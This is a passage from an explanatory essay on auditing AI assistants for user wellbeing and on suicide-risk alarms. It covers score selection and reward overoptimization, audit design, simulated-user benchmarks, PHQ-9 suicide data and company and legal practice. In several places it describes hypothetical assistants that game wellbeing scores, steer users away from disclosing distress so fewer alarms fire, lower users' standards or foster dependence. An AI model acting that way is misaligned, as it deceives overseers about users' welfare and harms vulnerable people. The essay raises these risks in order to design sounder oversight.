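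This luck doesn't hurt users, since any of the 20 would have served them equally well. It only inflates the winner's score, and a second audit with new users would correct that.

Selection is more worrying when versions differ in how much they game the score. If the differences are independent and normally distributed, the real share of a version's lead is

real share = variance of true effects ÷ total variance of the scores.

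Suppose the standard deviation between versions is 0.02 for true effects on wellbeing, 0.04 for the effects of gaming and 0.02 for sampling error. True effects then account for 0.0004 ÷ 0.0024, or one-sixth, of the variance in scores. The highest-scoring of 20 versions would appear 0.09 points better than average, and still 0.08 points better in a second audit, but only 0.015 points of that lead would be real. Users would gain a little, but they could lose if the versions that game the score most also tend to make people's lives worse.

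*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented selection of this kind on Chatbot Arena, where people compare replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. To see how much luck could contribute, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the site, but anyone can check the argument about luck. The researchers recommend publishing every score and limiting how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three.

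### How far selection moves a model

Researchers usually measure drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when two models give every reply the same probability and grows as their probabilities move apart. If a model writes n replies and the developer always keeps the one with the highest score, the standard formula is

drift = ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n.

| Number to choose from (n) | Drift | Lead of the best by luck alone, in standard errors |
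|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 2.05 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 |

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this formula gives an upper limit on the drift, not the exact value, as many papers had assumed. For example, if a model answers only yes or no, with equal probability, always keeping the better answer can't move it by more than ln 2, or about 0.69, however large n is. The formula is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to write the same reply twice. It can also describe a choice between versions if each version is treated as one random draw from the developer's usual process.

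The classic measurements of what such selection does to quality come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, who used models of the GPT-3 generation. A large reward model played the part of human judges, and smaller reward models learned to imitate it. The researchers selected replies by a small model's score and then checked them with the large one. As n increased, the large model's score rose and later fell, following the curve

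true gain = d × (α − β × d), where d = √drift.

The constants α and β depend on the small model's size and training data. The researchers chose the curve's form using results with n up to 1,000, and it also held in a later test with n up to 60,000. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, choosing among 20 candidates gives a true gain of 0.92. The gain peaks at 1.00 with about 150 candidates and falls to 0.66 with 60,000. So choosing from a few candidates can bring most of the benefit, and choosing from far more loses part of it.

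The real peak for wellbeing scores could come earlier or later. Gao and colleagues' experiments used no human judges, and they note that their setup leaves out any gap between the behavior people label as good and what they want. They also advise against using drift to compare selection with reinforcement learning, which drifts much further for the same improvement.

### Which decisions leak least?

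The formulas for selection assume that each version is a fresh random draw, but staff learn from audits. If version 7 scores well, they will make version 8 more like it, and over enough rounds this optimizes the assistant for the scores as a training algorithm would, but more slowly. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) describes a similar problem in data-analysis competitions, where entrants often scored much better on a test set they had used repeatedly than on one used only once.

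*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows that revealing less information about test data limits the risk of misleading results when the data is reused. If an analyst has received k bits of information from the test data, the chance that the next analysis misleads is at most 2ᵏ times what it would be with fresh data. If that chance is one in a million with fresh data, it is at most about one in 1,000 after ten pass-or-fail results. After ten scores reported to three digits, there are 10³⁰ possible sets of results, so the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

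The decisions an audit might inform can be roughly ranked using the same measure, bits of information. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when yes and no are equally likely.

| Use of the audit | Information the developer receives |
|---|---|
| Halt a release for clear harm, which happens one time in 20 | About 0.3 bits on average |
| Pass or fail, equally likely | 1 bit |
| Name the best of 20 versions | About 4.3 bits |
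| Report every version's score by topic and age group | Much more |
| Train on each user's answer | The most |

Using the audit only to decide whether to halt a release reveals the least about it to staff, because the result is usually the one they expected. But staff who learn only that a version failed will struggle to fix it. If they learn that scores fell among people who talked about loneliness, they can look for the cause, but they also learn what the audit is sensitive to. One solution is to explain the failure and then replace the questions that revealed it.

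Dwork's guarantee applies to reusing the same data. Recruiting new users for every audit avoids that reuse, but staff can still learn which of the assistant's habits raise users' scores on a familiar questionnaire.

### A workable audit

An audit that takes these problems into account might run as follows:

1. An outside body writes down the measures, the dates and the threshold for halting a release before it sees any answers.
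2. It randomly assigns users to the current version or the new one.
3. Three months later, it questions both groups, including people who have stopped using the assistant.
4. It analyses the answers once, then tells the developer whether the version passed.
5. It changes some of the questions before the next audit.

The wording of the threshold matters as much as the number. A developer might agree to halt a release if scores fall significantly, or to go ahead only if the data rule out a fall of 0.05 points. These rules reward very different behaviour. The table again assumes a standard deviation of 2 and 95% confidence intervals.

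| Chance of release | 2,500 answers per version | 25,000 answers per version |
|---|---|---|
| Version that lowers scores by 0.05, if only a significant fall halts it | 86% | 20% |
| Version that lowers scores by 0.05, if the data must rule out such a fall | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Version with no effect, if the data must rule out such a fall | 14% | 80% |

If only a statistically significant fall in scores halts a release, the developer benefits from running a small audit that is unlikely to find anything. Requiring the data to rule out harm gives the developer a reason to run a large one. It also matters to limit how often the developer checks the data. A developer who checked at ten evenly spaced points and stopped at the first pass would release the harmful version about 10% of the time, instead of 2.5% with a single check.

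Such an audit would differ from much current research because it would use random assignment and follow up with people who leave. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026), a four-week study of the wellbeing chatbot Ash, included only people who completed questionnaires at both the start and the end. It was observational, so it can't separate the chatbot's effect from ordinary recovery. Zhang and colleagues handled leavers better in their year-long study of Character.AI users. Of the 439 people who returned, 108 had stopped using chatbots, and the researchers kept them in the main analysis. They also applied a statistical correction for the people who didn't return.

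The outside body should hold the answers because a developer who has them can look at them early, publish them selectively or train on them later. It should also do the random assignment itself and confirm that the version it audits is the one the developer releases. Singh and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena did not guarantee that the tested and released versions matched.

Current outside assessments only partly meet these conditions, and they concern models' behaviour more than users' wellbeing. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR and three other organisations would work inside the company, with rules on conflicts of interest and publication. One of them, the research group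 Transluce, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the access appears much more restricted than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. A wellbeing audit would need less access to the model but much more access to its users, who would have to agree to let an outside body contact them.

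### Auditing without users

A cheaper kind of audit uses simulated users instead of surveying real ones. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues collected 809 measures of how an assistant behaves, such as whether it recommends professional help or makes value judgements for the user. They tested ten models in six scenarios per measure, which gave 48,540 conversations. One language model played the user and put pressure on the assistant, and another judged whether the behaviour occurred. Outside experts reviewed a sample of cases, and their majority verdict matched the judge's in 83.3% of them.

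MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* reports that models showed desirable behaviours in 68.7% of tests but avoided undesirable ones in only 53.1%. They were worst at supporting users' own learning. In emotional conversations, they avoided encouraging the user to keep talking only 1.7% of the time. The simulated users deliberately pressured the models, so these figures don't measure how often the behaviours occur in ordinary use.

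| | ImpactBench | Audit of real users |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Behaviour in simulated conversations | People's answers weeks or months later |
| When results arrive | Before release | After people have used the assistant |
| What it can catch | Habits that someone thought to list | Unforeseen harm, if it is large enough |
| Main weakness | Doesn't show how people are affected | Misses small effects and people who don't answer |

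ImpactBench could catch the assistant that makes Nadia dependent while her wellbeing score is still rising. But MIT Media Lab acknowledges that ImpactBench scores don't directly measure effects on users, and calls linking them to real outcomes an essential next step. *ChatBench* gives a reason for caution from a simpler setting. When people answered test questions with a chatbot's help, the model's accuracy on its own did not predict theirs.

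A developer could sensibly use ImpactBench to reject bad versions of an assistant early and ask real users about the rest. But its measures and transcripts are public, so a developer could also train on them, which would make a high score weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

### Does an audit need consequences?

An audit that can't affect a release may be a waste of effort. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that outside evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions. But once an audit can halt a release, staff have a reason to work towards passing it, and Goodhart's law applies again.

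American school tests show how this can happen over many years. States use their own tests to hold schools to account, while the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of pupils and has little effect on individual schools. *Two Watches* (Reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared the two from 2009 to 2024. Changes in state and NAEP scores correlated at 0.74 to 0.83, but state scores rose faster, by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. At that rate, the gap would reach a quarter of a standard deviation in a decade.

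Teaching to the test is one possible explanation, but state tests and NAEP also cover somewhat different material. An earlier study of Texas, *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* (Jacob, 2007), found that differences in skills and format explained the faster gains on the state test among fourth-graders but not among eighth-graders. The high correlation is also encouraging, because it suggests that a measure with consequences can become inflated and still be quite informative.

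A developer could copy this arrangement by using one set of wellbeing questions to halt releases and keeping another in reserve. The outside body would use the reserve set, perhaps with long interviews, only to check whether the first set still measures how people are doing. If the two sets began to give different results, that body would replace the first, but a good result on the reserve set wouldn't get a version released.

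Scoring above the main audit's passing threshold should also bring no extra reward. Staff who earn a bonus for each extra point have a reason to keep searching for ways to raise the score, but they have little reason to continue after a version passes if it only has to avoid clear harm. The incentive is still strong when a version falls just below the threshold, which is another reason to limit retries.

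Replacing questions makes the new answers hard to compare with the old ones. So many states changed their tests between 2013 and 2015 that only 17% of state score trends remained comparable. A wellbeing audit could keep a few questions fixed and change the others. It would also need new questions if the developer later trained on answers to the old ones, as Anderson and colleagues propose to do with validated follow-up answers.

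### Biased answers and small effects

Keeping the scores out of training doesn't make them accurate. If two versions of an assistant lose the same kinds of users, the errors may largely cancel when the versions are compared. They won't cancel if the new version drives away more unhappy people, and even a careful follow-up will miss some of those people, as Anthropic's survey of Claude users did. A version that lowers people's standards can also score better in the audit than one that improves their lives. This change in standards, called response shift, can happen even if the assistant was never trained to cause it.

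Small effects can accumulate unnoticed. Suppose each new version lowers life satisfaction by another 0.02 points. A large enough audit designed to rule out a fall of 0.05 would pass most of these versions, yet life satisfaction would be 0.2 points lower after ten releases. To detect this, the outside body would need to compare new versions with a fixed older one as well as with their immediate predecessors. That becomes harder as the old version falls behind in other ways, and few users will want to keep it for years.

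If 2% of users each lose two points and nobody else's score changes, the average falls by only 0.04. Auditors could instead count how many people in each group drop by two points or more, but illness, bereavement and job loss also cause such drops. If 5% of people would have dropped that far anyway, the harm raises the share to about 7%. A large audit would easily detect that increase, but it couldn't identify which of those people the assistant had harmed.

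## Can users' own reports warn of deterioration or suicide risk?

A wellbeing audit can show that more users are getting much worse, but not which ones. An alarm uses one person's answers to flag that they may need help, whatever the cause.

An alarm could work like this:

1. A user fills in a short questionnaire, and a program checks the answers against a rule.
2. If the answers meet the rule, the assistant asks what has happened, whether the user feels safe and whether there is someone to turn to.
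3. If the replies are worrying, the assistant offers to connect the user with a person, such as a nurse, or with a crisis service if the danger seems immediate.
4. Someone checks on the user again over the following weeks.

An alert rule can use a fixed threshold, a marked worsening or both. With WHO's threshold of 50 on the WHO-5, a man who always scores 44 triggers an alert every week, while a woman who drops from 88 to 60 never does. A rule that flags any fall of 20 points would flag her but not him. It would also miss Ines, whose score fell by 16 when her mother went into hospital.

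Therapy feedback systems base their warning threshold on earlier clients' scores. As *A routine outcome measure for youth mental health* explains, researchers estimate a typical starting point and rate of change, then set the threshold near the bottom of the expected range. The system in *Why do patients go off track?* also uses an answer about suicidal thoughts. An assistant's users aren't on a course of treatment, so a developer would have no recovery curve to compare them with and would probably have to use each person's own earlier scores.

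Results from these systems also suggest that a warning does little unless someone knows how to respond. In the largest meta-analysis that de Jong and colleagues review, feedback reduced symptoms by 0.17 standard deviations among clients who were not progressing as expected, barely more than among clients in general. When therapists also received tools for finding and solving the problem, the estimated reductions for these clients ranged from 0.35 to 0.49. Some recent studies found no benefit from warnings alone, and their results suggest that warnings without guidance can demoralise therapists.

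### The PHQ-9's question about death and self-harm

In the ninth item of the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, people report how often in the last two weeks they have had thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm. They can answer "not at all", "several days", "more than half the days" or "nearly every day". Researchers in the United States have compared these answers with later medical records and death certificates.

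A 2013 study of 84,418 outpatients by Gregory Simon's team found that people who reported frequent thoughts of death or self-harm were about six times as likely to attempt suicide in the following year as people who reported none. *Risk of Suicide Attempt and Suicide Death* (Simon et al., 2016) then followed 509,945 adults in four health systems. Over two years, the risk of a suicide attempt was about 0.5% after an answer of "not at all" and 3.5% after "nearly every day". The corresponding risks of death by suicide were 0.04% and 0.19%. The difference in risk shrank over time but was still clear after 18 months.

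The item is much less useful for predicting what will happen this week. Even among people who answered "nearly every day", about 1 in 500 attempted suicide within seven days and about 1 in 10,000 died. Of the people who died by suicide within 30 days of completing the questionnaire, 36% had answered "not at all". Choosing a different threshold only exchanges one error for another:

| Answer that sets off the alarm | Share of attempts in the next month that it catches | Risk of an attempt within two years among those flagged |
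|---|---|---|
| "Several days" or more often | 61% | Under 2% |
| "More than half the days" or more often | About 35% | About 3% |

Clinicians had usually seen the answers and may have acted on them, so the risk could be higher when nobody acts. Simon and colleagues conclude that short-term prediction isn't feasible and that prevention should treat suicidal thoughts as a lasting vulnerability. If an alarm led to one message and then nothing for six months, the user would go without support for most of the period of raised risk.

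*Does Suicidal Ideation as Measured by the PHQ-9 Predict Suicide* reports on 391,492 patients of the US veterans' health service, followed for about a year and a half on average. The last column below is calculated from the study's counts.

| Most recent answer | Veterans | Deaths by suicide | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 343,635 | 222 | 1 in 1,550 |
| Several days | 30,570 | 49 | 1 in 620 |
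| More than half the days | 8,698 | 17 | 1 in 510 |
| Nearly every day | 8,589 | 22 | 1 in 390 |

Veterans who answered "nearly every day" were four times as likely to die by suicide as those who answered "not at all". But 40 times as many veterans answered "not at all", so they accounted for 72% of the suicides.

This share is twice the 36% that Simon and colleagues found, partly because it covers a longer period. Among veterans who died within 30 days, 61% (19 of 31) had answered "not at all". The patients also differed. Most of the veterans completed the questionnaire at an ordinary primary care visit and only a third had a psychiatric diagnosis, whereas most questionnaires in Simon and colleagues' study came from people with a recent mental health diagnosis or treatment. An assistant's users are probably more like the veterans in this respect, so a developer should expect the question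 to miss many people who later die by suicide.

### What happens with a million users

Suppose an assistant has a million users, 5,000 of whom are at acute risk. Its alarm flags 80% of the people at risk (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the others unflagged (its specificity).

| | At acute risk | Not at acute risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,000 | 99,500 | 103,500 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 895,500 | 896,500 |
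| Total | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 4,000 of the 103,500 alarms are correct, or about 4%. The general formula is

share of alarms that are correct = at risk × sensitivity ÷ (at risk × sensitivity + others × (1 − specificity)).

The alarm is still informative, since a flagged user is nearly eight times as likely to be at risk as the average user. But so many users are not at risk that wrongly flagging 10% of them produces most of the alarms.

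Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, combined 53 studies of algorithms that predict suicide or hospital-treated self-harm, mostly from health records. They found the algorithms no better than the older risk scales. They also considered a hypothetical algorithm that is ten times as likely to flag someone who will go on to the outcome as someone who won't. If it predicted suicide in the general population over a year, 0.1% of its warnings would be correct. If it predicted repeated self-harm among people who had just left hospital after harming themselves, 66% would be. More of its warnings would be correct in the second case only because the outcome is 1,600 times as common.

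Spittal and colleagues conclude that such algorithms are too inaccurate to screen for people at risk or to decide who gets treatment. For people who go to hospital after self-harm, they recommend assessing every patient's needs and offering effective aftercare to all. A developer could apply the same principle by making help easy to find for every user, including the 1,000 whom the alarm misses, and using the alarm only to start a conversation.

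The first response to an alarm therefore has to suit the 96% of flagged users who are not at acute risk. There are about 25 of them for each person at risk, so a response does more good than harm only if its average benefit to a person at risk is more than about 25 times its average harm to the others. A kind question could easily meet that condition, but sending the police probably wouldn't, because tens of thousands of people who are not at acute risk would get a frightening visit.

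Further questions can narrow the group before human review. If they have the same sensitivity and specificity as the first alarm, and their errors are independent of its errors, 3,200 people at risk and 9,950 others remain. About 24% of these alarms are correct, but the number of at-risk people missed rises from 1,000 to 1,800. At 15 minutes per case, a weekly alarm would need about 80 full-time reviewers instead of 650. In practice, the errors would overlap, because someone who honestly reports feeling terrible in a questionnaire will tend to say so again. The people whom the further questions rule out shouldn't be ignored, since many of them will be unhappy and the assistant can still offer them ordinary support.

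### What companies do and what the law requires

Companies already look for signs of suicide risk, mainly in what users write. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) calculates that this would be more than 1.35 million people a week if ChatGPT has 900 million users.

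The estimate is uncertain because such conversations are rare, which is also why most alarms are wrong. OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of these conversations, as in a test for a rare disease. If a detector wrongly flagged one user in 1,000 (0.10%), those errors would equal two-thirds of the published figure. The company gives no error rates for its detector.

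OpenAI also reported that its updated GPT-5 model met the company's standards in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. But clinicians agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time when judging whether replies about mental health, emotional reliance and suicide were acceptable. These tests measure what the model writes, not whether users then got help.

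The company has since made two changes that go beyond single conversations. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes one of them, Trusted Contact. An adult user can nominate another adult, who has to accept. If software detects a possible serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message giving the general reason and asking them to check in on the user.

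The other change addresses warning signs that are spread over several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that, in rare high-risk cases, a model now writes brief "safety summaries" of earlier conversations that ChatGPT can use later. In internal tests on suicide and self-harm, this improved the rate of safe replies by 39%. The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, but a mistaken note about a suicidal crisis could affect how ChatGPT treats someone in later conversations.

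California regulates the basic response. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers "companion chatbots", which it defines as systems that give human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over time. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, but the definition might well cover a general assistant that people confide in. Under the law, an operator must:

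- have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, and publish its details
- refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline
- from July 2027, report each year how many such referrals it issued and what protocols it uses, without any personal information about users
- use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation"

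Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law doesn't require a human to review a case or anyone to find out whether the user got help.

*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports on research which found that chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to refer users to help. Even a referral may not be enough. NPR reported on a 29-year-old woman who died by suicide in 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT for months, while her therapist and family didn't know how ill she was. ChatGPT had recommended the national crisis line, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that people who intend to die need a connection to someone trained to assess the risk and get them into care.

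### Asking users or reading their messages

Asking users and detecting risk from their messages fail in different ways.

| | Asking a standard question | Detecting risk from messages |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be found | People who answer, and answer candidly | People who write about their distress |
| When | At set times | Whenever the person writes |
| Typical mistake | Missing someone who says no | Flagging a novelist, or a worried friend |
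| What the user knows | That someone has asked | Possibly nothing |
| Evidence | Studies of later attempts and deaths | Mostly tests of how the model replies |

If a suicidal crisis begins two days after a user answers a weekly questionnaire, the questionnaire can't catch it, but a message sent that night might reveal it. *Understanding Why Patients May Not Report Suicidal Ideation* describes interviews with 26 people who had attempted suicide within 60 days of answering "not at all" to the PHQ-9's question about thoughts of death or self-harm. Many said they had not been having such thoughts when they answered. Some described attempts they hadn't planned at all, often after heavy drinking.

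People may also tell a machine things they would keep from a person. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* (2021) describes a study in which nearly 60% of people who had reported suicidal thoughts in an app denied them in a phone interview less than 24 hours later. This is encouraging for both methods, since both work through a screen. But it is a problem for follow-up, because a nurse who phones a flagged user may hear that everything is fine and close the case.

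Detecting risk from users' messages works best when the assistant also asks them directly. A user who writes "I can't do this any more" might mean a marriage, a job or staying alive, and the assistant can find out which by asking. Asking also lets the user correct a mistaken detection before anyone else hears of it.

### Hidden distress and silence

About half of people with suicidal thoughts deny them when a professional or researcher asks, according to a review of 22 studies reported in Psychiatric News. The psychologist Joseph Obegi, who wrote the review, attributes much of this to how professionals ask and respond. In an interview study of 26 people, many feared stigma, an overreaction or losing control over what happened next. "I just didn't want anybody to freak out," one said. Another wanted her clinicians to feel that they were helping, and a user who has grown fond of an assistant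 could have the same motive.

*It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2018) asked 66 therapy clients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapist. Seventy percent feared practical consequences, above all being hospitalized against their will, and some believed that disclosing even mild thoughts could lead to this. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if that threat were reduced or controlled. All 66 had concealed such thoughts, so the figures don't show how common these fears are among people who speak up.

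An alarm's accuracy therefore depends partly on how the developer responds to it. Suppose the developer in the earlier example starts calling the police, users find out, and half of the people who would have disclosed their risk stop doing so. The alarm now catches 2,000 people instead of 4,000. If other users answer as before, there are still 99,500 false alarms, and only about 2% of alarms are correct. The developer might respond to the missed cases by intervening even more forcefully, which would lead more people to hide their risk.

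A missing score is harder to interpret, partly because its meaning depends on whether anyone asked for one. Veterans who completed a PHQ-9 had a higher suicide rate than those who didn't (53 versus 37 per 100,000 a year), presumably because their health service gives the questionnaire mainly to patients who may be depressed. So a missing score is not in itself a sign of danger. It would be more informative if someone whose scores had been falling stopped answering after months of regular replies. Even then, the right response is something light, such as a message that asks how the user is and makes clear that they needn't reply.

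### When fewer alarms look like success

If a company treats a falling number of alarms as success, it recreates the problem with training on wellbeing scores. Helping people reduces alarms, but so do easier changes that result in fewer people getting help. Staff could raise the threshold, drop the ninth item or ask less often. An assistant trained to avoid alarms could learn to change the subject when a user starts to sound hopeless.

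Training on the scores would have a similar effect even if nobody rewarded the assistant for fewer alarms. If it taught Tomas to rate his life by a lower standard, that would also keep his scores above the threshold that triggers an alarm.

Public reporting can also give operators a reason to detect less distress. California's law requires them to report how many referrals they make, and an operator may worry that a high number will make headlines. The number is also hard to interpret. A high count may mean that many users are in distress, that detection is good, or that the operator shows a hotline notice at every mention of death to avoid being sued. A low count may mean that few users are in distress or that the detector misses many who are.

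An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often a chatbot brought up the subject, according to a California Legislature analysis. Reporting the second count could have discouraged operators from letting chatbots ask users directly about suicide, which an alarm depends on. But that version also required regular independent audits, which a California State Assembly analysis also describes and the enacted law leaves out. An auditor could have checked whether a low count of detected suicidal thoughts meant that few users had them or that the detector missed them.

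It would be better to judge an alarm by what happens to the people it flags and the people it misses. For flagged users, a company could report how quickly someone responded, how many reached the help they were offered and whether they would disclose their distress again. To learn about the people the alarm misses, an outside body could interview a random sample of consenting users who were not flagged. This would be expensive, because in the example a sample of 10,000 such users would include only about 11 people at acute risk. But without some check of this kind, the company can't tell whether a drop in flags means that fewer users are in distress or that the alarm is missing more of them.

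### Consent before a crisis

Users can decide how candid to be only if they know what their answers may trigger. Before the first questionnaire, the developer should explain in plain words which answers lead to more questions, who might see the answers, and when anyone would act without the user's permission. Some people will disclose less after reading this explanation. But many people who hide suicidal thoughts already expect a drastic response, so if the actual response is mild, explaining it could also make people more open.

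Trusted Contact has several features worth copying. Users choose the contact, can remove them at any time, and are told before the contact might be notified. The contact doesn't see the conversation. The feature's weakness is that people have to set it up in advance. When a reporter tested it for NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a new user wasn't prompted to set it up, and ChatGPT's voice mode at first suggested that the feature belonged to another app. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no numbers.

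Wilcox would like to offer the feature to all users before any emergency. People in peer support groups for suicidal thoughts had also asked for something like it, so they could choose a contact while thinking clearly. But Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, doubts that a chatbot's prompt will persuade people to name a contact if they have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts. People seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, and naming a friend may feel like burdening that friend further. For some, a trained stranger would be a better first contact.

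Detecting risk from messages also threatens privacy, because software has to examine many private conversations to find a few dangerous ones. OpenAI says it keeps its safety summaries brief and temporary, which would limit the harm from a leak or a mistaken label. A developer could also let users see and correct these summaries. It should not share alarm data with insurers or use it for advertising or to train the assistant, since a person who admits to wanting to die is asking for help and hasn't agreed to any of these uses.

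If an outside body runs an anonymous audit that includes the PHQ-9's ninth item, someone may report suicidal thoughts every day and get no response, because the auditors can't trace the answer to a person. The auditors can use the PHQ-8, which omits the question, or keep the question and arrange for someone to respond. If they omit it, they should still show every participant where to find help.
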